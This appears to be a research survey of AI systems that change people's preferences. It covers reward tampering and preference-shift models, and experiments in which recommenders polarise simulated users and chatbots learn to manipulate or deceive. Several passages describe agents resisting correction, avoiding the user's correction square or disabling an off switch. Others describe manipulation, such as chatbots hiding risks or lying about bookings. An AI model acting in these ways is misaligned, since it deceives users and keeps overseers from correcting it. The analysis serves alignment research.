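The hedonistic agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by this agent's standard, no policy is better than always setting utility to the maximum. After that it has no reason to win at chess, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive and keep its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to entering the command because it doesn't predict how the command will change its later play. It might enter the command by accident and win 0.8 games while expecting 1.8.

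The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, since a later version that gained nothing by winning would lose more games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change. That result shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever policy a realistic agent changes to, its actions remain optimal by the original utility function. The proof doesn't cover the chessboard program, which the agent might still alter to report wins.

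If these agents had the addict's values, the ignorant one would try the drug and the realistic one would abstain. The hedonistic one would compare the addict's 5 with the abstainer's 2 and become addicted on purpose. This comparison assumes that the two numbers are on a common scale.

Realistic planning looks like the best of the three as long as the original utility function is right. If the designers want to correct a mistake in it, the agent has the same reason to resist them as it had to avoid the command. The 2016 paper lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the related problem that a realistic agent that learns what people want through updates to its utility function will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

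### Letting someone else change the reward

Work on correcting agents led to a more favourable view of ignorance. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose reward function a user can update. The agent moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first favours rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares to switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

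A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of whatever rewards it receives, so it sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The designer can remove this incentive by having the agent judge its plans at step k with the reward function it has at that step. The agent then maximises Σ R(s_t; θ_k) instead of Σ R(s_t; θ_t), where θ is now the setting of the agent's own reward function. But the agent's goal may still change later, so the designer must also decide whether the agent should plan for that.

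An agent aware of the inconsistency (the realistic agent under another name) predicts that a corrected reward function would make it stop collecting rocks, so it walks around the user and keeps collecting them. An unaware agent plans as though it will pursue its present goal to the end. It sees no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it walks over the user's square, receives the correction and collects diamonds. Its indifference lets the user correct a mistake, whereas a similar indifference put the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper at risk of damaging itself.

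Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between aware and unaware agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent results without anyone choosing. They cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of an action from what the agent does next, tend to produce aware agents. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best action next, may produce unaware ones. The unaware agent may also waste many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, only to have to push them out again later.

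The proof that an unaware agent has no reason to influence its reward function assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function is "private", meaning that it can't directly affect that state. The second assumption is plausible for a number stored in a program, but much less so for the θ of a DR-MDP, because what people want affects what they do. The soup-making robot described earlier had a reason to control its partner's tastes because the partner acted on them.

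Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that can plan for corrections without resisting them. One agent treats the user's input as evidence about a fixed intended goal, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. Another works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, and pursues that reward. This is close to the natural shifts objective, which uses the ratings Bob would have given if left alone. Both agents may have a reason to seek more information, which is usually welcome but could in principle extend to interrogating the user by force. The first agent may also ignore a real correction if it judges the correction uninformative, and the second may do so if the user would not have made the correction under the safe policy.

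### Planning again at every step

Carroll and colleagues mostly consider an assistant that makes one plan for H steps and carries it out. In an appendix, they consider one that looks H steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. Under initial reward, the plan it makes at step t maximises

E[ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + … + R_{θ_t}(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}, s_{t+H}) ]

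The "initial" self is now the person at step t. The assistant uses θ_t to plan all H steps, although at the next step it will discard that plan and make a new one with θ_{t+1}. Carroll and colleagues call this essentially identical to the unaware agent, except that the changing reward function is the person's. It is also naive planning. An assistant serving the potential addict would supply the drug once, planning to stop, but then replan and keep supplying it. If it stuck to its first plan, it would supply the drug once and refuse afterwards.

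In the paper's table of best policies under initial reward, an assistant with a fixed plan pushes Derek, the would-be poet, into writing and keeps him at it. An assistant that re-plans also pushes him into it but stops once he is unhappy. If giving up poetry restored his ambition, it would push him back into writing. Similarly, the recommender shows clickbait throughout if its plan is fixed, but if it re-plans, it switches to news when the user becomes disillusioned.

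If the system optimises Bob's initial reward, it behaves the same whether it keeps a fixed plan or re-plans, unless something other than the system changes his mind. Suppose he starts out influenced and recovers despite the videos. The fixed plan would convert him again, because it still uses the ratings he had as a conspiracy theorist. A system that re-plans would use his new ratings and leave him alone.

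Re-planning makes the natural shifts objective worse for an influenced Bob. The best fixed plan, as before, is to show him one video and then nothing, and under it he recovers after the second day. But the video keeps him influenced. When the assistant re-plans the next day, it calculates how he would develop if left alone from then on, and finds that he would spend one more day as a conspiracy theorist. The best new plan therefore also starts with a video. Bob ends up getting a video every day, even though the assistant always plans to stop the next day.

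| Objective and example | One plan, carried out | A new plan at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward, Derek | Keep him writing poetry | Push him into poetry, stop when he is unhappy |
| Initial reward, recommender | Clickbait throughout | Clickbait, then news once the user is disillusioned |
| Natural shifts, Bob influenced at the start | One video, then nothing | A video every day |
| Real-time reward, recommender | News, then clickbait at the last step | News throughout, if it looks at least two steps ahead |

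The result in the last row has a different cause. A recommender with a fixed plan switches to clickbait at the last step because it will not have to serve the disillusioned user afterward. If it re-plans, the end of the plan moves one step later each time, so it never reaches the last step. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which preferences don't change. An agent can keep earning 1 per step or leave for a single larger reward, after which it earns nothing. If it looks at least two steps ahead and re-plans, it always plans to leave at the last step and therefore never leaves.

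How far ahead the assistant looks also determines whether it converts Bob under real-time reward. Influencing him yields more reward only over three or more steps, so an assistant that looks two steps ahead leaves natural Bob alone forever, while one that looks three steps ahead converts him at once. The paper's table gives this threshold correctly for Diana and her trainer but puts Bob's one step too low, even though the two examples have the same payoffs. Re-planning doesn't change the results for ParetoUD or for the constraint against any change in how θ develops. Both still lead to the default action in all four of the table's examples.

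### Can an assistant commit where a person can't?

Carroll and colleagues say they avoid most of the consistency and self-control problems that economists have studied, because an AI assistant can credibly commit to a plan, "assuming the person cannot switch it off". Alice wants such an assistant when she asks it to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. It would play the same role for her as the bank's savings plan.

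Many current systems work more like the re-planning assistant. Carroll and colleagues note that if developers train a chatbot to optimize each reply separately, using it for a whole conversation amounts to re-planning before every reply and looking only one step ahead. A system trained over longer conversations may carry out a long plan, but only until its developers retrain it on new feedback, which reflects people's preferences at that time.

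The assumption about the off switch is also strong, because the commitment is meant to restrain the same person who wants to use the switch. Suppose an assistant plans to let the potential addict try the drug once and then to withhold it. After the trial, continuing is worth 5 to the person and stopping is worth 1, so they have good reason to switch the assistant off. If they succeed, the first self gets 0, as under naive planning. An assistant that foresaw this would advise against trying the drug unless it had more than a 2/3 chance of staying on, by the same calculation as for the clinic.

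Such an assistant could also gain by disabling the switch, which would raise the first self's outcome from 2 to 3. The realistic agent resists correction in the same way, but to protect its own utility function rather than a person's earlier wishes. The consistency problem is now between the person and the assistant instead of between the person's successive selves, and the assistant may well be the stronger party.

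It's also not clear that the assistant should hold the person to the first self's plan. The addict's numbers could equally describe someone who wants to visit a choir once out of curiosity, but would want to sing every week after one rehearsal. An assistant committed to the original plan would keep this person from going back. Carroll and colleagues point out that research on self-control mostly deals with cases where everyone agrees on the right course of action. Commitment is plainly useful in those cases, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether a new wish is more like the addict's or the singer's.

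How well an off switch works also depends on the system's objective. An assistant committed to natural Bob's ratings will keep withholding the videos even if his friends convert him. Influenced Bob rates that at −100 a step, so he will want to switch the assistant off. But if a system that maximises real-time reward has converted him, he gets a video at every step, which he rates at 100, and won't want to switch the system off. The switch can therefore protect natural Bob only if he uses it before the first video changes his mind.

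## Which alignment problems appear only when the reward is a state?

Once a system that maximises real-time reward has converted Bob, he no longer wants to switch it off. Older models can represent parts of this problem. A non-stationary MDP can include the change in his ratings, and an MDP with θ in its state can also include the videos' role in causing that change. We can find out which problems need all the features of a DR-MDP by removing one feature at a time and checking whether the problem remains.

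A problem needs a DR-MDP if it disappears in the exogeneity test and can't be detected from the total reward in the present-self test. In the exogeneity test, θ follows the same course whatever the agent does, so a problem that disappears depended on the agent's power to change the person. In the present-self test, only the self who is present at a step rates that step. If the total reward then doesn't reveal the problem, detecting it requires ratings from absent selves.

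Some failures that involve changing preferences do not require the reward to be a state. Suppose Bob gives up conspiracy theories on Tuesday after talking to his sister, but the service keeps showing him conspiracy videos because it learned his ratings on Monday. The service didn't cause the change, so the problem remains when θ is exogenous. Real-time reward also registers the mistake, because Tuesday's Bob rates each video at −100. Any model in which rewards vary over time can represent this failure.

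### Reward lock-in

If Bob starts out influenced, a system that maximises his initial reward keeps him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", adapted from "value lock-in", which writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill use for advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society. Reward lock-in can happen to one person using one product. In another example from the paper, engineers fit a reward model to a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then train a therapy chatbot to score well on it over long simulated conversations. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

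Retraining the system on Bob's newer answers helps only if something else happens to free him just before the engineers collect them. Otherwise he is still a conspiracy theorist and asks for more videos. Suppose that after each video he has a 1 per cent chance of being natural at the next step, that the engineers relearn his ratings every 100 steps, and that between retrainings the system converts him again whenever he recovers. He then has a 1 per cent chance of being natural on any retraining date, so he waits 10,000 steps on average before retraining helps. If the engineers relearned his ratings at every step, he would wait about 100.

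Lock-in disappears in the exogeneity test, because there Bob recovers whatever the system does. The system might still send him videos he no longer wants, but that is only the problem of outdated ratings. In the present-self test, lock-in looks like good service, because keeping Bob influenced for three steps earns a real-time reward of 300, while leaving him alone earns −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. Natural Bob would give the videos −300, but that rating is never counted because he is never present to give it.

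### Serving an ambition that does not survive success

Optimising a person's present reward function can also lead them to abandon it. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

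In the paper, unhappy Derek rates each step as a poet at −10. Suppose that ambitious Derek rates each of these steps at 10, and that both rate any other step at 0. If the assistant encourages him from the start and he becomes a poet at the second of ten steps, the initial reward, which uses ambitious Derek's ratings throughout, is 90. But Derek is ambitious only for the first step and unhappy for the other nine, so the real-time reward is −90. If unhappy Derek rated each step as a poet at −1,000 instead, the initial reward would still be 90 and the assistant would still encourage him.

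Carroll and colleagues find it objectionable to keep someone permanently dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they have given up. A possible defense of the assistant is that Derek said he wanted to write even if it made him unhappy, and many people admire artists who make that choice. But those artists usually still care about their work, and Derek no longer does.

If Derek were going to lose his ambition by the second step anyway, a designer could avoid the problem with the natural shifts objective, which would use his later ratings. But he loses his ambition only by fulfilling it, so his natural evolution never includes the unhappy poet. The problem therefore depends on endogenous change. It is still visible in the present-self test, because the −10s appear in the real-time total. An ordinary MDP with Derek's mood in the state would be enough to reveal it.

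### How the horizon changes the incentive

Researchers have disagreed about whether systems that plan further ahead are more likely to influence people. Some recommend short horizons for safety, while others have found incentives to influence people even at a horizon of one step, or argued that a longer horizon can remove these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives the system more time to make up for any reward it loses by influencing someone, and lets the system take into account harm that appears only later.

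They prove a theorem about recovering the cost. It applies to a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two reward functions, in which the person can move from the original one to the other only if the agent takes a particular influence action, and can never move back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. The condition is

r̄(some policy, starting just after the influence) − max r̄(policies that never influence) > ε

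for some positive ε. If it holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof uses a policy that takes the shortest route to a state where the influence action is available, uses that action, and then follows the policy with the higher average. In a finite deterministic model, behaviour under a fixed policy eventually repeats in a cycle, so the averages exist. The number of steps before the influence is fixed, so their effect on the average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. So for each policy that never influences the person, there is a horizon h beyond which the influencing policy leads by more than εh in total. If there are finitely many such policies, the longest of these horizons works for all of them.

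The paper's proof assumes that there are finitely many policies, which is true only if policies ignore the date. This gap is easy to fill, because any path through a finite deterministic model consists of repeated cycles plus a remainder of bounded length. A policy that depends on the date can therefore earn at most a fixed total amount more than the best long-run rate would give.

By the theorem, no finite initial objection protects a person over every planning horizon. Suppose conversion subtracts 1,000 points when it happens and adds one point per step afterwards. A system that maximises real-time reward will convert the person if it plans a little over 1,000 steps ahead. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he can recover, but the same arithmetic gives his threshold of three steps.

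Mathematically, this result is about investment, and it would apply equally to a patient who takes a nauseating pill to get well. But in the DR-MDP, the person's original self may reject the later gains, and real-time reward leaves out that self's ratings of them. If the person were going to change anyway, the system would have no reason to invest in changing them.

The condition about averages matters, because influence can pay for a while and then stop paying. In a worked case from the paper's appendix, the agent's first choice commits it to the same action at every later step. Inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, while the person still has the original reward function, and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. For any horizon H above 2, influence earns

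−20 + Σ_{t=2}^{H−1} (11 − t) = −½H² + 11½H − 41

An app might pester someone for two weeks until they take up a hobby, which they then love but enjoy a little less each week.

| Horizon in weeks | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Influence | −20 | −3 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 19 | 15 |

The app can change the person only if the horizon is at least two weeks, and doing so is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 weeks. Training the app on quarterly results would therefore lead it to influence the person, but training it on monthly or yearly results would not. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the long-run averages in that case are equal.

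Clickbait is a form of influence that increases total reward only over short horizons. Suppose a trusting user rates news at 3 and clickbait at 4, while a disillusioned user rates news at 1 and clickbait at 0. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions the user. A recommender that considers only the next step shows clickbait for the extra point. If it then shows news for nine steps, its total reward is 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 30 for showing news throughout. A recommender that plans further ahead avoids this loss, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a system learn how to make its users addicted. The harm from clickbait depends on endogenous change, since the user would otherwise lose trust at the same time whatever the system showed. Detecting it doesn't require ratings from any self other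 than the user's current one at each step, because the disillusioned user's low ratings already reduce the total.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose one video at a time, picking whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, but that prediction depends on what it will recommend next. If engineers repeatedly deploy it, collect new data and retrain it, they are in effect carrying out policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating a policy's long-term value and improving the policy. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the recommender converges on the best plan for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest treating the longest period covered by the system's metrics as its real horizon.

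### The same numbers, a different verdict

An AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. Her ratings and transitions are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of videos, yet many people would want the system to encourage Diana but leave Bob alone.

Carroll and colleagues use the pair to argue that even if there is a right behaviour, the structure of a DR-MDP may not determine it. Suppose that natural Bob and energised Diana are the selves who should count, and that a system serves one of them, chosen at random. Any objective that uses only the ratings and transitions treats both the same, so it treats one of them wrongly. A designer who knew about these two people could write an exception, but nobody could write one in advance for every way a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and political loyalties.

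A critic could reply that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's. *Moral Change or Noise?* supports this view, concluding that alignment requires understanding how a preference change came about. The transition function of a DR-MDP includes the probability that a video will convert Bob, but not whether it does so by evidence or deception. Carroll and colleagues accept that the specification leaves things out, but doubt that engineers could ever obtain everything relevant, especially in the form of numerical rewards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes rewarding an AI for acting against users' true preferences as a failure of alignment. To apply that standard here, a designer would first have to decide which version of each person has the true preferences.

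The same difficulty arises in multi-objective models. One planner might have to weigh ten minutes' delay against a unit of pollution, and another might have to weigh it against a serious injury. The numbers in their models could be identical, but nobody would use the same weights for both. Multi-objective models therefore need a value judgement from outside the model, as the DR-MDP does.

The difficulty also arises when the agent has no influence over the reward. Suppose one person resolves every morning not to drink and wants a drink every evening, whatever their assistant does. Another resolves every morning not to work late, then becomes absorbed in writing a novel and wants to continue. Their ratings could have the same pattern, but many people would side with the drinker's morning self and the novelist's evening self. The problem therefore remains under the exogeneity test, and the present-self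 test hides it. Real-time reward favours converting Bob and nudging Diana, with a total of 100 over three steps in each case, so the totals don't distinguish the cases.

### Does the system need to gain from the change?

The influence incentives in a DR-MDP include side effects, which matters for both Bob and Derek. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proposed a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows represent causes and whose nodes include the agent's decision D and its utility U. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

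E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision d. The left side is the expected utility if X responded as though the agent had chosen d, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. If changing X in this way makes a difference, X is a means by which the agent gets utility. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path of arrows from D through X to U.

We can treat a whole plan as one decision and calculate this for the examples, assuming that θ affects nothing except the person's ratings.

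| Case | Score of the best plan | Score if only θ took another course | Influence incentive? | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, real-time reward, three steps | 100 | −300 | yes | yes |
| Natural Bob, real-time reward, two steps | 20 | −90 | no | yes |
| Influenced Bob, initial reward, three steps | 300 | 300 | yes | no |
| Derek, initial reward, ten steps | 90 | 90 | yes | no |

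Neither concept includes the other. Over two steps, the system's best plan is to leave natural Bob alone, so it doesn't influence him, but it still has a control incentive because it would do worse if he became a conspiracy theorist who disliked being left alone. In the last two rows, the system gains nothing from the person's later reward function, yet every optimal plan changes how it develops. A designer who looked only for control incentives would miss both the lock-in case and the unhappy poet case.

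Everitt and colleagues show how to remove a control incentive from a recommender. The designer rewards it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks, so changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. Because the model has to predict the clicks of a user whose opinions haven't changed, they suggest training it on how users respond to each post when it appears on its own.

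*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this approach and explains when it is safe. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. For example, there may be no ethical way to rank a user's possible political beliefs. As in the natural shifts objective, the agent evaluates each action as though the delicate part would develop as it does under a default action. The agent therefore has no incentive to control the delicate part, but may still change it by accident.

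This is safe if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that undirected actions are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. But they say that nobody knows how to prove stability, and that experiments can't in general identify the required causal effects beyond a single step. Derek is not stable, because the assistant ends his ambition just by pushing him towards poetry.

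### Which problems pass both tests?

| Problem | Disappears if θ is exogenous? | Invisible if only the present self rates? |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses outdated ratings | no | no |
| Initial reward locks Bob in | yes | yes |
| Serving Derek's ambition makes him unhappy | yes | no |
| A long horizon makes an unwanted conversion pay | yes | yes |
| Clickbait pays over a short horizon | yes | no |
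| Bob and Diana have the same numbers | no | yes |
| Real-time reward overrules both selves | yes | yes |

Any problem about influence easily passes the exogeneity test, so the present-self test mostly decides which problems qualify. The three problems that pass both are lock-in, conversion that yields more reward over a long horizon, and the case described earlier in which every self prefers inaction but influence yields a higher total. In each, the system obtains high ratings by creating or keeping the self who gives them. Models of policy-caused change can already handle clickbait and Derek's unhappiness if the designer includes trust or mood in the state.

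A designer could also detect all three problems in a multi-objective MDP that has θ in the state and one objective for each self's ratings. Detection depends on whether the model includes both the agent's effect on θ and the ratings of absent selves.

### Preferences about how one's preferences change

A DR-MDP still leaves out something that many people care about. Diana might hate being nudged but want to become energised. She can rate the nudge but not the change in herself, so Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate transitions between reward functions. One could write

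R_θ(s, ϑ, a, s′, ϑ′)

where θ is the self who is judging, and ϑ and ϑ′ are the person's reward parameters before and after the step.

Suppose tired Diana still gives −100 to a nudge, but adds 120 whenever she goes from tired to energised. A nudge that energises her is then worth 20 to her, more than the 10 for being left alone, while a nudge when she is already energised is still worth −100. If she had to include the bonus in her rating of the nudge itself, she would give both nudges 20. Natural Bob could instead subtract points for being converted, and his numbers would then no longer match Diana's.

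But rewarding a change directly creates a loophole. If Diana starts out tired, the trainer's best plan over three steps is now to nudge her, do nothing, then nudge her again, for 20 + 10 + 20 = 50. The trainer would let her become tired again so that it could collect the bonus for energising her twice. Diana could close the loophole by subtracting 120 whenever she becomes tired again. The best plan would then be to leave her alone for two steps and nudge her at the last, for 10 + 10 + 20 = 40, which she probably didn't intend either.

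Kanwal and Tran use constraints instead of rewards to represent such wishes, which they call meta-preferences. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that change the person in permitted ways. One of their constraints, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from short-term wants to lasting values:

Σ_t γ^t D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

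Here s_t includes the person's beliefs as well as the state of the world, D measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, and ε is the amount of disagreement allowed. If each layer gives a probability for every action, D could measure the distance between the layers' probability distributions.

Suppose D is 1 when Diana is tired, because she wants to rest but still values fitness, and 0 when she is energised. With ε = 1 and no discounting, leaving her alone for three steps exceeds the limit, while nudging her throughout stays within it. The constraint helps Bob less, because although a half-converted Bob might be torn between his old values and his new friends, a fully converted Bob could be as coherent as he was before. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, which would protect him better. Those limits would have to be based on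 something other than Bob's current wishes, since a system that can change what he wants may also change how he wants his preferences to develop.

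## Do trained AI systems show the influence that the model predicts?

So far, Bob's video service has followed the best policy for an objective that its designer chose explicitly. Developers rarely choose between objectives such as initial and real-time reward. They train on clicks, ratings or comparisons, so to predict what the system will do, we have to work out which objective the training resembles. Experiments can then test whether trained systems influence people as we would expect from that objective.

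### Matching training methods to objectives

Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to DR-MDP objectives under three assumptions. The system must observe enough to tell which θ the person giving feedback has. People with the same θ in the same situation must change in the same way, so that the system can learn from many people at once. Training must also cover the situations and values of θ that the system will encounter later. A developer who thinks they are learning a single reward function R is then learning R_θ, where θ depends on when people give their feedback.

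A recommender that learns from clicks over time, as noted earlier, comes close to real-time reward. If people instead judge a whole conversation after it ends, the closest match is final reward:

maximise E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Here θ_H is the person's reward parameter after the last action. Even over one step, a system with this objective converts natural Bob, because a video scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10.

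Developers have often trained chatbots on comparisons of single replies. If each reply counts as one step, this resembles myopic reward, which picks the action with the highest

E[ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

at each step and ignores everything later. A myopic service leaves natural Bob alone, but it never stops showing videos to an influenced Bob. People judge a reply after reading it, though. If each word counts as a step, the same training resembles final reward, and a chatbot can gain by flattering readers or hiding information from them before they give their verdict. So a service trained one step at a time will leave Bob alone if he rates the video as he was before watching it, and convert him if he rates it as he is afterwards.

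| Training method | Whose rating counts | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender learns from clicks over many steps | The viewer at each click | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot learns over whole conversations from a rating of each reply | The user at each turn | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot learns from one rating at the end of a conversation | The user at the end | Final reward |
| Chatbot learns from comparisons of single replies | Someone who has just read the reply | Myopic or final reward |
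| Chatbot trains over long simulated conversations with a reward model learned in advance | The user before the conversations | Initial reward |

These matches are loose. A system that can't tell one θ from another learns a mixture of ratings from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues compare this mixture to a privileged reward that belongs to nobody, and expect it to create influence incentives too. When paid annotators judge other people's conversations, the system's direct incentive is to influence the annotators, which may or may not involve influencing the users.

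### How one step at a time can become a plan

A system that picks each video by its predicted effect on a whole session can come to act as though it planned ahead if engineers keep retraining it. In Bob's case, two rounds of retraining are enough. Suppose the service predicts the total rating for a three-step session, picks the action with the higher prediction, and occasionally tries the other one to collect data. At first, apart from these trials, it always does nothing. Its data then show that doing nothing leads to a total of 30, while a video at the start leads to −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, because the service gives the newly influenced Bob no more videos. But the data also show that influenced Bob likes videos, so after retraining the service shows them to him. In the next round, two more videos follow each experimental first one, and the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. After the second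 retraining, the service starts every session with natural Bob by showing him a video, which turns him into influenced Bob.

Carroll and colleagues prove the general result assuming accurate predictions and a stable environment. Real services have neither, and they often re-rank videos for variety. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much this reduces a system's ability to influence people.

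The training procedure can have a similar effect even without long-term metrics. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" if a learner does not act on it, and reports that population-based training can reveal such an incentive. This procedure trains several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Even if each learner looks only one step ahead, the copying favours those whose earlier choices happened to make their users easier to please.

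### Recommenders with simulated users

The first experiments used simulated people, whose preferences the researchers could read directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users' preferences gradually shifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to show them. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The study compared a myopic recommender with two that used reinforcement learning over ten steps. One of these two had a penalised objective, which also counted how users would have rated the content with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

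| Recommender | Rated by users' preferences at the time | Rated by their initial preferences | Rated by their preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The columns correspond closely to real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts. Planning ahead raised real-time reward by moving users away from their earlier preferences, as the DR-MDP predicts. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty removed most of the effect and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

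Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a recommender that showed simulated users 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed, based on research on social media, that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. A strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others, and polarisation could raise the 40 per cent to as much as 75 per cent. Showing this user an opposing article instead of a left-wing one therefore lost 0.3 expected clicks, but could help to gain up to 0.35 on each later left-wing article.

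The recommender, which used Q-learning, spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out which side the user was on and the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side. For the rest of the sequence, it showed articles the user now clicked on more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with the sides reversed. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it mostly followed their existing tastes. It also used the strategy on types of user that weren't in the training population. The recommender kept learning to polarise people even though it gained little reward by doing so. A crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar rewards.

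Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish this from an agent tampering with its reward function. The reward was always the number of clicks, and only the users' likelihood of clicking changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. An ordinary MDP with click probabilities in the state can represent everything in this experiment. The experiment does not show how the original user would have rated what came later.

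Farquhar and colleagues tested whether removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences would stop those preferences from drifting. They simulated ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and trained recommenders with the population-based method. When they removed the incentive by the method described earlier, preferences drifted less and accuracy stayed about the same. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused drift. Drift on a real platform would therefore be weak evidence that its recommender had learned to cause it.

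In all three simulations, the researchers programmed users to change in response to recommendations. The same users developed differently under different recommenders, so an exogenous model can't fit the results. The first two experiments show that standard training can find and use an opportunity to influence people if one exists, but they can't show how often such opportunities arise with real people.

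### Language models trained on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, they collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and trained the model on them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too. In one version, only 2 per cent of users would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved well with the rest. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity.

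The remedies tested were only partly effective. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to three quarters of the training data. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, a booking assistant no longer lied about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

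Most of this behaviour doesn't require anyone's reward function to change.

- The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and users who asked political questions already held the opinions that the chatbot learned to praise. A model with a fixed θ for each user would fit both cases.
- The booking customers came to believe something false about their ticket. Their ratings changed because their beliefs did.
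- Some users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.

The undecided users most resemble Bob, because the chatbot gained by influencing them first and getting their approval afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, although they think a model could learn to pick out the few people who would respond this way. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result offers little reassurance about systems trained with the better methods of 2026.

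None of these experiments included real users. Williams and colleagues cite a user study from the same year by Wen and others, in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Training on human judgement can therefore lead models to influence real people, but in that study the models influenced what the annotators believed about an answer.

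### What has been found with real people?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how chatbots affect people over longer periods. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The sycophantic group also rated their social lives lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent about as much time with other people.

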